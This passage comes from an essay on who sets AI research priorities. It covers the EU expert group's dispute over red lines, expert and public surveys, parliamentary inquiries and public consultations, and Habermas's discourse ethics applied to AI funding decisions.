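Nobody in the group represented the general public as such. People could comment through the European AI Alliance, an online forum whose members included citizens, companies and academics. According to the European Commission, the forum had more than 4,000 members and gave detailed feedback on the guidelines. Its members had no vote in the group.

#### What it recommended for research

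In June 2019 the group published 33 recommendations on policy and investment. *Commission-appointed panel publishes recommendations for artificial intelligence research* (Science|Business, 2019) reports that the group called for a European roadmap for AI research, more money for basic and applied work, long-term funding and more centres of excellence. It also wanted EU-funded AI projects to respect its ethics guidelines. The advice came while the EU was deciding how to spend a proposed €94.1 billion on research under its next programme.

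Most of these proposals were for more research and better conditions for researchers, with little about what to cut, so they would have pleased almost any AI researcher. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the plan to identify key sectors for applied research, but Chivot (2019), writing for the centre in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, complained that the group had put too much weight on ethics. By contrast, Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, criticised the recommendations for largely ignoring who holds power over data and computing infrastructure.

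The group's influence on the research agenda is hard to establish. It asked for more centres of excellence, but the Commission was already planning to publish a call for a network of them within two weeks. The Commission ignored a more distinctive proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, according to two of the group's ethicists, Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented an association of 850 universities in the group. His support for the professorships may well have been sincere, but it shows that academics, like companies, bring their own interests to a commission.

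Metzinger and Coeckelbergh also complained that the Commission had written its 2020 White Paper on AI without direct input from the group, whose members read about it in the press. The Commission lists the White Paper among the initiatives that drew on the group's recommendations. Both accounts can be true, because officials can use a published report without consulting the people who wrote it. But the members then have no chance to object when officials drop one of their proposals.

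#### The dispute over red lines

The group's sharpest conflict was about what Europe should never do with AI. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had to draft non-negotiable limits, or "red lines". Klöver and Fanta report that after several workshops the list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

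None of these remained a red line in the guidelines. Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had instructed him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives had threatened to leave if it stayed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC also said that industry had pushed the red lines out. The December 2018 draft called the same uses "critical concerns", and a Microsoft official publicly approved of the change. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who represented the industry association DigitalEurope, replied that the work had been balanced and that Europe had to prevent misuse without stopping innovation. Her reply there did not address the alleged threat. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best document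 on the subject anywhere.

Academics as well as companies used threats. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including systems that might escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, both academics, threatened to withdraw unless it was removed. The group reduced the section to a footnote, which recorded that many members thought such risks unrealistic. Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on some of the removed text, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

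The group's second report restored some of the red lines. According to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by an organisation that three members of the group founded, the report proposed a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and restrictions on developing autonomous weapons. It also recommended defining red lines in dialogue with stakeholders, which Metzinger thought he had already been doing. The EU's AI Act of 2024 banned social scoring, but it does not cover military AI and exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The Act therefore does not cover research on autonomous weapons, the item on Metzinger's list that most directly concerned the research agenda.

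### The Singapore Consensus

Experts have agreed more easily on narrower questions. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to identify priorities for AI safety research. They included Chinese and American academics, government officials and staff of rival companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), sorts the problems into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

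A planning committee that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the policy scholar Xue Lan of Tsinghua University prepared the list, starting from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that 33 governments had backed. Participants commented on a draft and discussed it at the meeting, and the organisers revised it. The list includes research on the risk of losing control of AI, a subject the EU's experts had reduced to a footnote six years earlier.

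The organisers invited specialists and officials but no lay panel. For much of the list this hardly matters, since lay people could not say which methods for testing a model's honesty are worth developing. The framing is more open to dispute, because the participants asked how to make advanced AI safe but not whether companies should build it, or how fast. The summary presents trust in AI as a way to give "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". Nobody represented people who would prefer less innovation for a while. The list has no budget, so its effect depends on what companies and funders do with it.

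### CIFAR's workshops

In 2017 the Canadian government launched a $125 million national AI strategy and had CIFAR run it. As part of it, CIFAR held ten "AI & Society" workshops in eight cities between March 2019 and January 2020, on subjects such as health care, children and Indigenous communities. About 25 people attended each. CIFAR called the events inclusive and diverse, but Rasky (2022), in *Workshopping AI*, examined CIFAR's reports and concluded that the workshops had admitted only academics, officials, activists and other professionals, whom CIFAR described with terms such as "thought leaders" and "community leaders". The organisers recruited participants largely through their own professional networks.

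CIFAR did not publish attendance lists, so Rasky had to rely on general descriptions and may have missed an occasional lay participant. Activists and community leaders may also know a good deal about how AI affects people who did not attend. Still, Rasky observes that many of the participants knew little about AI. If so, CIFAR cannot justify excluding ordinary people on the grounds that they lack technical knowledge, since it was willing to teach beginners if they held influential positions. In a related series of events, CIFAR and a partner institute taught more than 125 policymakers the basics of AI before asking for their recommendations. In 2025, Canada's AI Strategy Task Force drew similar complaints about who gets invited.

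### Where experts and the public differ

It would matter less that commissions leave the public out if experts wanted the same things from AI as everyone else. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had presented or written papers for AI conferences, so their answers may not represent everyone who works in the field.

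| Share who said that | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| They are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| They worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |
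| They want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The two groups disagree widely about what AI will bring but largely agree in wanting regulation and personal control. Part of the disagreement is about facts. AI experts know more than most people about what the technology can do, but this does not make them experts on the labour market, and many of them earn their living from AI. The public's answers are also untutored in Kitcher's sense, and some might change if people spent a weekend considering good evidence. The survey therefore does not show what a well-ordered agenda would contain, but it does give a reason to doubt that AI researchers would reach that agenda on their own.

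Researchers' views on the public's role are less well documented. A British project that included University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers worldwide about the benefits and harms of AI and about involving the public in their work, and separately surveyed more than 3,500 people in the UK. Public Voices in AI's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public want* reports an "enormous appetite" for public involvement among AI researchers, developers and decision-makers. But the team noticed this while presenting its findings in spring 2025, presumably to people who were already interested. Newer polls, including AP-NORC's from September 2026, surveyed only the public, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed.

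### Lay members and public champions

As a remedy, *How to involve the public in the development of artificial intelligence*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, proposed appointing a "public champion" to every commission and expert group on AI to speak for the public. This would cost little, and the champion could ask questions such as "who asked for this?" during drafting, when the answers could still change the text.

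But Nesta added that the champion might be an expert in science communication. Such a person could report what the public thinks but would still be a professional picked by the government. RAi UK, the UK's responsible AI programme, likewise set up a working group on public participation whose six listed members are all specialists in technology policy, research or public engagement.

Appointing ordinary citizens as members would fit the purpose better, but a single seat gives little influence. One citizen among the 52 members of the EU's group would have had less than 2% of the votes, and Arnstein would have called the arrangement placation. By Metzinger's account, industry got its way more by threatening to leave than by voting, and the threat worked because the Commission wanted the companies' support. A citizen's threat to leave would have put little pressure on the Commission.

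Lay members also need the right to discuss the important questions. Rasky cites the sociologist Anne Kerr, who studied British genetics forums of patients, carers and scientists. The lay participants could comment on minor matters such as the wording of consent forms, but not on the future direction of genetics research, and the final recommendations reflected only the experts' views. In the Public Voices in AI project, members of a citizens' panel advised on the research and its publicity, and were most fully involved in an online comic about AI. Rasky suggests giving lay members formal powers, such as the right to make the final changes to a report, to make up for experts' advantages.

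Medicine has gone further. Since 1995 the US Department of Defense has given patients and survivors full votes, alongside scientists, on the panels that assess proposals for its breast cancer research programme. Most have no scientific training, but they have experience of the disease that many of the scientists lack. Choosing equivalent members for a panel on a general-purpose AI model is harder, because the model may affect a translator, a schoolchild and a prisoner awaiting parole in different ways.

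## Parliaments and public consultations

Patients gained their votes on American breast cancer grants through politics. Advocates campaigned for more research, and in 1992 Congress gave the Department of Defense $210 million for it. People who favour parliaments think the public should influence AI research in the same way. Voters elect representatives, who pass budgets and laws, and between elections ministries and committees invite comments from anyone.

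### The case for elected legislatures

In an election, someone who has never used a chatbot has the same vote as the founder of an AI company, whereas influence depends on spending in a market and on appointment in an expert commission. Voters can also remove legislators whose decisions they dislike, but they had no such power over the members of the EU's expert group.

Legislatures can also pass laws that companies and ministers must obey, whereas a company may ignore a petition and a minister may shelve a commission's report. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching personal data, although intelligence agencies continued parts of the work. In 1990 the British Parliament made it a crime to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. An expert committee had proposed the limit,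 but only Parliament could impose it on private clinics as well as universities.

A parliament decides on AI research alongside hospitals, roads and taxes, so its members have to consider what else the money could buy. Bodies that deal only with AI rarely have to make that comparison.

Some supporters of public participation think certain decisions belong to legislatures. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, argues that activities organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, and that matters of great public concern or that involve enforcing the law need a stronger form of legitimacy than a workshop can give.

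### Himmelreich's argument against wider participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. The first of his five objections is that the demand rests on weak grounds. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Broad participation is expensive. It takes money and time, and it may lead to less well-informed decisions.
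2. It therefore needs a justification. Something calls for democratic legitimation if it coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or involves them in a system of cooperation, such as an economy.
3. AI adds none of these. It coerces people only where an institution such as a court already does. Its pervasive effects come from the social structures around it, and it neither creates nor extends systems of cooperation.
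4. So AI does not need public participation of its own, and the costs are not worth paying.

Participation faces four other objections. The first is that it is redundant, because existing institutions already govern AI. The second is that it requires resources, such as time, money and contacts, that the most marginalised people lack, so those who are better off will dominate it. The third is that the public has moral blind spots and would create new moral problems. The fourth is that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it, such as discriminatory hiring software, because a majority may be content with the discrimination.

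Himmelreich's approach to democracy in AI is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of inviting more people into more decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* likewise favors indirect democratic oversight, because wide participation could be inefficient and place a heavy burden on citizens. It adds, however, that AI might make mass deliberation easier.

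#### The replies

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) accept that participation is costly and that not everyone should take part in everything. But they argue that AI coerces people in a broad sense, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of it once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They add that nobody can separate the effects of AI from those of society, since developers build values into a system when they decide, for example, what counts as fair.

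People cannot opt out of AI, which is a good reason to put it under democratic control, but a parliament could provide that control. People cannot opt out of electricity or banking either, and most countries govern both through laws and regulators.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, further challenge Himmelreich's claim that participation is redundant. They imagine a law that permits generative AI only if its output carries a watermark. Passing it would not mean that voters had decided companies may replace translators with watermarked software. They concede that when a legitimate law expressly allows or forbids something, no further democratic decision is needed in principle. But laws leave many important choices open, and legislators may have overlooked some of the people affected.

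Himmelreich could answer that when a parliament leaves a matter open, it has chosen to leave it to employers, unions and existing labour law. That is sometimes true, but legislators also leave matters open because they never thought of them, as happened in most cases with chatbots before 2022.

To address the burden on participants, Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying them and asking them more about the governance of AI than its design, because questions about design demand more work. They also think a process that gives oppressed groups an effective voice would probably reduce injustice, though they accept that there may be better ways to do so. In one of their examples, civil servants in Dutch municipalities have developed algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. Tighter control of the administration would help there, which supports Himmelreich's own proposal.

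In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments about democratizing AI as misconceptions, but accept that democratization may have drawbacks.

Most of this dispute is about AI systems that people already encounter. Himmelreich's argument seems to apply even more strongly to research that is still in the laboratory, because that research coerces no one. Collingridge's dilemma weakens this conclusion, because if citizens get a say only when a system has pervasive effects, they get it after others have chosen and funded the research.

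### The Bundestag's commission of inquiry

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, examined AI for two years through a commission of inquiry (*Enquete-Kommission*), which began work in 2018 with 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. Two of its members, Schröder and Röspel (2020), report that the commission and its six project groups met 94 times. The groups covered the economy; the state; health; mobility; the media; and work, education and research.

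The commission's experts had party connections. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, a list of the project groups' members, lists the computer scientist Katharina Zweig with the Left party and Hannah Bast with the Greens. This gave the opposition its own specialists, an advantage over a commission whose members a government picks alone, but nobody could sit on the commission without a party's backing.

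Bundestag committees meet in private unless they decide to admit the public, and the AI commission did much of its work in private. An earlier inquiry was more open, with public sessions and an experiment in online participation by citizens, according to the Bundestag report on that inquiry's working methods.

The AI commission published its report of about 800 pages on October 28, 2020, with 71 dissenting statements and six replies to them. The dissents let readers see which proposals lost and who had wanted them. In the EU's expert group, by contrast, the dispute over red lines became public largely because Metzinger talked to the press.

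#### What the public could comment on

The Bundestag hired two organisations to consult the public. Liquid Democracy's *Enquete Commission AI* describes an online platform where, in spring 2020, people could answer the commission's questions and comment on one another's answers. The nexus Institute planned focus groups for people whose views mattered but whom the platform would miss. Participants would assess the commission's results and point out what it had overlooked. The organisers would then write an expert opinion based on the comments and present it at a symposium with the commission.

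Neither organisation's account of the platform project gives the number of participants.

The timing was poor for anyone interested in research. Participation started more than a year into the commission's work, when it already had results to show. The Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), a summary of preliminary results from the project group on work, education and research, is dated September 7, after the consultation project had ended. People who commented online cannot have seen that version. The final report followed seven weeks later, which left little time for further discussion with the public.

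Commission members could track their own demands more closely. Schröder, a trade unionist on the commission, compared its report with 21 demands from the service workers' union ver.di. He judged that the commission had fully accepted 15, including a ban on autonomous weapons and more research on safety and working conditions. It had partly accepted four. The two it had not accepted were state-funded part-time leave for training and better protection for whistleblowers. Schröder was assessing his own side's success, but nobody made even this kind of assessment for the people who commented online.

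#### What followed

The commission could only advise. In a parliamentary question answered in April 2020, some members of the Bundestag (2020) urged the government to act promptly on the recommendations, fearing that others would otherwise make changes that were hard to reverse and might harm the public. The government made the largest funding decision before the report came out. In June 2020, it raised its planned AI spending up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion as part of its pandemic recovery package.

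When the report appeared, the president of Bitkom (2020), the German digital industry's association, called it a mammoth work and a lasting reference, but parts of it soon became outdated. The commission thought it very unlikely that AI would approach human abilities in the short or medium term, so it concentrated on narrower systems already in use or expected within a few years, but ChatGPT appeared two years later. The commission's members made the same kind of mistake as the British royal commission that worried about dust, though few experts anywhere did better in 2020.

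### Calls for comment in three countries

Ministries consult the public more often than parliaments do, usually by publishing a document and inviting written comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three such calls, in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They chose these countries partly because their governments published the comments, whereas Canada, for example, withheld them for privacy reasons. They listed the respondents by type and asked what information each government had provided, how widely it had advertised the call and whether it had used the comments.

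| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 public | 326 | 73 |
| Submissions per million inhabitants | About 19 | About 1 | About 1.4 |
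| Largest group | Individuals (36% of public submissions) | Individuals (74%) | Academia (57.5%) |

Australia made the most effort. Besides the written call, it held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 roundtables with 204 more, though it did not release the participants' names. Interest may also have risen because, during the consultation, a royal commission reported on the Robodebt scandal, in which an automated scheme had unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare.

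The American call came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. It contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Officials advertised it mainly in the government's official gazette and in speeches at Washington think tanks.

Colombia's science ministry gave people just over a week to comment on its draft roadmap. It had released the draft two days before the call opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. Only three of the 73 responses came from civil society organisations.

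#### Why Aaronson and Moreno found no feedback loop

For Aaronson and Moreno, a feedback loop requires officials to tell people what they heard and then change something because of it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry said the comments had improved the document, but it kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. In the United States, a senior official said the NTIA had listened to concerns but did not specify which ones, and the agency's report did not explain how comments had influenced it.

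Australia came closer with its interim response in January 2024, which described what people had said and linked particular submissions to planned measures, including a temporary group of experts to design rules for risky uses of AI. Aaronson and Moreno, who added two grades to the IAP2 spectrum, still found that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but that none had been responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which created the advisory group and named submissions that had asked for such measures. However, the group closed in September 2024, and its members were specialists.

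The study's method can detect influence only where officials document it. In July 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting downloadable models for the time being, which is roughly what many commenters wanted. They may have persuaded the agency, or it might have reached that view without them. Unless officials explain their decision, commenters cannot tell whether writing was worth their time. Aaronson and Moreno report that only 32% of people across the rich countries of the OECD think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

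Part of the explanation is legal. Since 1946, US agencies have generally had to take comments before issuing a binding rule, and courts can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection. The NTIA requested comments for a report, which carries no such duty. Aaronson and Moreno recommend wider advertising, regular online town halls and clearer background material. These steps would probably bring in more comments, but officials could still ignore them unless a law required officials to respond.

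### The American calls of 2025

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000 comments in about five weeks, roughly thirty times as many as the NTIA received, and published them in April.

The number of comments made little visible difference. More than 400 actors, directors and musicians urged the White House not to weaken copyright for the benefit of AI companies, while OpenAI and Google asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted work. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July, does not mention copyright. OpenAI had also asked for relief from state AI laws. Under the plan, agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. But the Trump administration favoured light regulation before anyone had commented, so OpenAI's request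 may not have influenced the plan.

In the second call, open from April 29 to May 29, 2025, the government asked how it should rewrite the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which sets priorities for federally funded research over several years. It was particularly interested in research that companies are unlikely to do because it brings no quick profit. A member of the public could have argued for speech software for people with rare conditions, for instance. But the government had already set the goal of American leadership in AI, so anyone who wanted slower progress had to argue against that goal. In the July Action Plan, the government called the research plan "forthcoming" and already assigned it some priorities, such as work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

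### Limits of the parliamentary route

Laws take years to make. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released during that time, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The German project group on work, education and research concluded that AI changes too quickly, and has too many uses, for detailed legislation. It advised the legislature to set the basic conditions and enable other bodies to fill in the rest. This advice is sensible, but following it would return many of the decisions to unelected people.

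Legislators also depend on the industry for information. Aaronson and Moreno observe that officials tend to rely on people who have developed or invested in AI and therefore have an interest in how it is regulated. Congress once had independent advisers in its Office of Technology Assessment, but it stopped funding the office in 1995. Parliaments can remedy their lack of knowledge by hiring engineers. An essay published by Publix calls for more direct democratic control. It rejects the argument that only large technology companies have the knowledge, money and speed to win a race against undemocratic rivals, and that decisions should therefore be left to them.

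Elections are an imprecise way to express a view on AI because voters choose on many issues at once. Suppose five people each vote for whichever party, A or B, they agree with on at least two of three issues: AI, taxes and health. Two agree with Party A on all three. The other three each agree with Party A on one issue, a different one for each voter, and with Party B on the other two. Party B wins by three votes to two, although on each issue three of the five voters prefer Party A's policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Real elections need not turn out this way, but the example shows that a government can win fairly and still lack majority support for its AI policy.

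Companies decide most AI research, and parliaments don't vote on their budgets. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes this as evidence that existing democracies cannot control AI at all. It quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that the American Constitution separated the people "from power over their economic life" and left voters powerless against owners. On this view, democratic states that fail to restrain economic power are working as designed. The 14-day limit on embryo research is a counterexample, since it applies to private clinics that receive no public money. But embryo research was a small field with few powerful investors, and a limit on training AI models would threaten hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

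### The United States at the end of 2026

AI became a national election issue in the United States in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). These concerns are mostly about AI's effects, and few indicate which research legislators should fund or stop. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. Voters can thus put AI on Congress's agenda even when they choose their representatives mainly for other reasons.

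Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. By then the company has done the research and spent the money, though the prospect of a refusal might lead it to choose different research at the start.

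The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would make officials less dependent on what the companies tell them. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, making it the only one of the three proposals that deals directly with the common complaint that AI is developing too quickly. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A separate bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

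The White House has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. Under an accord signed with President Trump in September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord took far less time than a statute would have, and it has the backing of an elected president. But companies can abandon voluntary commitments, as Google did with its weapons pledge. The accord's commitments also concern how companies manage risk, and leave them free to decide what to build.

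Each of the bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. WilmerHale also expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which do not require the president's approval. Committees could use them to make companies disclose research plans on which the public has never been consulted.

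## Discourse ethics

Congress could make a company disclose its research plans and could restrict them by majority vote, but that would not settle whether the people who lose the vote have good reason to accept the result. Discourse ethics is a theory about such reasons. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) and Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), colleagues in Frankfurt, developed it from the 1970s onwards to explain what makes a norm, or rule about how people ought to act, valid. They concluded that nobody can justify a norm without debating it with the people it affects.

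### The two principles

Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), first published in German in 1983, contains the two principles of discourse ethics. According to the discourse principle, or (D), a norm is valid only if everyone affected approves, or could approve, of it as a participant in a discussion of reasons. Under the universalization principle, or (U), approving a norm means accepting the foreseeable consequences and side effects for everyone's interests if people generally followed it, and preferring them to those of the known alternatives.

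Suppose a proposal would let hospitals train AI on patients' scans without asking them. To apply (U), people would consider what would happen if every hospital did this, and whether every patient, not just most of them, could accept it when the hospitals could ask for consent instead.

Immanuel Kant had proposed a similar test in the eighteenth century, that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. One person can carry out Kant's test alone, but Habermas wanted a real discussion because people are easily wrong about what others need. As Thomas McCarthy explains in the introduction to Habermas's book, each participant may accept or reject the reasons offered and has to try to see the norm from everyone else's position. People's needs are also open to discussion and may change.

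Discourse ethics is more demanding than Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science. Kitcher's wise minister could find the right priorities without consulting anyone, but for Habermas those priorities would be only a proposal.

### The argument from arguing

Apel and Habermas thought that people who argue have already accepted certain conditions of fair argument, whether they realise it or not. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

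1. Someone who argues for a claim wants to convince others with reasons, and not merely to make them comply.
2. She would therefore contradict herself if she said "I convinced him by lying" or "we convinced ourselves once we had silenced the objectors", because in neither case did reasons do the convincing. Philosophers call this a performative contradiction. What the speaker says clashes with what she does in saying it, as in "It is raining but I don't believe it".
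3. So anyone who argues presupposes some rules. Everyone able to speak and act may take part. Each of them may question any claim, make any claim and express attitudes, wishes and needs. Speakers must be sincere, and nobody may use pressure to keep others from exercising these rights.
4. To justify a norm is to argue that the people it affects should accept it. Under these rules the argument can succeed only if all of them could freely do so, which is what (U) states.

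Apel believed this put the conditions of fair argument beyond doubt. In an essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), he considers the standard objection that each premise of an ultimate proof needs another to support it, so the proof goes on forever, runs in a circle or stops at a dogma. He replies that this applies only to proofs that derive one claim from another, and that a sceptic who argues against the conditions of argument has to rely on them to do so. Habermas was more cautious, and thought the test of self-contradiction could identify the rules of argument but not justify them, and that no moral norm follows directly from them.

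#### Where critics think it fails

Most of the criticism concerns the fourth step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, none of his critics and hardly any of his followers think that (U) follows logically from the rules of argument. For example, a research director could let a critic speak freely at a seminar, answer every point honestly and then spend the budget as planned. He would have argued fairly without giving her any say in what the laboratory does.

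Apel anticipated this reply. He argued that there is no other way to justify a disputed claim, so anyone who wants a justified answer to a practical conflict must follow the same rules to reach it. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to a director who only wants to get his way.

Habermas gradually retreated to presenting (U) as a hypothesis that best explains how people argue about morality. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib suggested dropping (U) and openly adding two moral premises, universal respect and equal reciprocity. A sceptic can reject these premises, so the theory no longer refutes him. This matters little for public engagement, because governments and companies that consult the public generally already profess equal respect, and critics can hold them to it.

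Amy Allen, another philosopher, raises a more serious doubt. She argues that Habermas relied on a picture of modernisation as a learning process, which makes European modernity look superior to other ways of life. If she is right, people elsewhere have reason to be suspicious when Europeans present these rules as universal. The rules allow them to voice that suspicion and to challenge the rules themselves, but only in a form of debate they did not choose.

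### Arguing, bargaining and voting

The philosopher Hermann Lübbe thought that a negotiated agreement between interested parties, such as states setting whaling quotas, is enough to justify a norm. In his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, Apel gives three reasons why such a deal is not a moral justification. A party that signs out of self-interest has a reason to cheat whenever it can escape punishment. Negotiators can succeed through offers and threats, which have no bearing on whether a norm is right. They can also agree at the expense of someone who is absent, as rival gangs might if they fully agree on how to run the drug trade without interruption.

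The dispute over red lines in the EU's expert group looks like bargaining in Apel's sense. If Metzinger's account is right, industry's threat to leave gave the other members a reason to concede, but no reason to believe that facial recognition or state scoring was acceptable. The people these systems would identify and score were not present for the discussions.

Voters, unlike bargainers, don't have to make a deal, but they don't have to give reasons either. Imagine that 100 people vote on whether employers may reject job applicants by software alone. The measure passes 70 to 30 because the 70 expect slightly lower prices, while the 30 expect to lose their chance of a job. Under (U), the 70 would still owe the 30 a reason that the 30 could accept, and they might have to change the proposal to find one, for example by giving every applicant the right to have a person look at the application.

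Apel and Habermas both accepted voting. Apel thought that a majority decision after public debate comes closer to what everyone affected would agree on than the judgment of an enlightened ruler or an elite does. Habermas treated a vote as a pause in a continuing argument. People have to decide at some point, and the result is acceptable for now to those in the minority, who can reopen the question later.

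### Pragmatic, ethical and moral questions

Habermas did not think everyone has to agree about everything. He distinguished three kinds of question according to the reasons that can answer them.

A pragmatic question is about the best means to an end people already have, such as whether a larger model or better data would detect more tumours. An ethical question, in Habermas's special sense, is about what kind of life is good for a person or a community. For example, the people of a small country might ask whether they want to fund AI in their own language because it is part of who they are. A moral question is about what is equally good for everyone, such as whether companies may test an unsafe system on people who have not agreed to it.

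Only moral questions call for the agreement of everyone affected. Specialists can answer many pragmatic questions, and communities may reasonably answer ethical questions differently, within moral limits. Kitcher similarly distinguished what experts know from what citizens value, but he did not distinguish a community's own values from its obligations to outsiders.

The boundary between ethical and moral questions is less clear than Habermas wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics, including Benhabib, who argue that ideas of the good life influence which moral norms people consider valid. For instance, whether an AI companion harms a lonely person depends partly on what one thinks friendship is for. The distinction is still useful in practice because it can prevent an expert from presenting a value judgment as a technical finding.

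#### From argument to law

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992, in English 1996), Habermas applied the theory to law. He reworded (D) to cover every kind of norm and derived from it a principle of democracy, which holds that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a legally organised process of discussion and lawmaking. Unlike in a moral discussion, participants may use pragmatic and ethical reasons as well as moral ones, and may make fair compromises.

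The public influences politics mainly from outside parliament. People argue in associations, newspapers and private conversations, and some of their arguments reach legislators, who turn them into laws. Habermas compared this to a siege in which the public surrounds the political system without trying to conquer it. Bohman notes in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State* that Habermas may have surprised readers who expected a defence of participatory democracy, because he built his radical principles into the ordinary institutions of a constitutional state.

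On Habermas's account, a parliament that consults nobody about AI could still act legitimately if public debate were lively and legislators followed it. William Scheuerman objects that Habermas never says exactly where public arguments enter the institutions or how they take effect there. The consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States suggest this is a real difficulty, since most commenters could not find out what happened to their comments.

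### An example: recognising emotions from faces

Suppose a science ministry wants to spend €20 million on software that recognises people's emotions from their faces. The EU's AI Act has banned such software in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, but it exempts research, so whether to pay for the research is an open political question even in Europe. Habermas would have left the answer to the people affected, so the example can only illustrate how a discussion might separate the issues.

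#### Stating the norm and finding the affected

The participants first need a norm to discuss. The ministry's proposal amounts to "a state may fund research on recognising emotions from faces and let anyone use the results". Under the universalization principle (U), they have to imagine that states generally do this, so they cannot assume that only their own well-run hospitals will use the software.

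Far more people are affected than the researchers and their future customers. They include patients who cannot describe their distress, employees and job applicants, people questioned at borders, and people whose faces move unusually, for example after a stroke. Some live in countries that would import the software. Habermas did not advocate world democracy in any strong sense, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, and thought self-government needs some solidarity among people who share institutions. So foreigners would have no vote on the ministry's budget, but their objections would still count against the norm.

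#### Checking the facts

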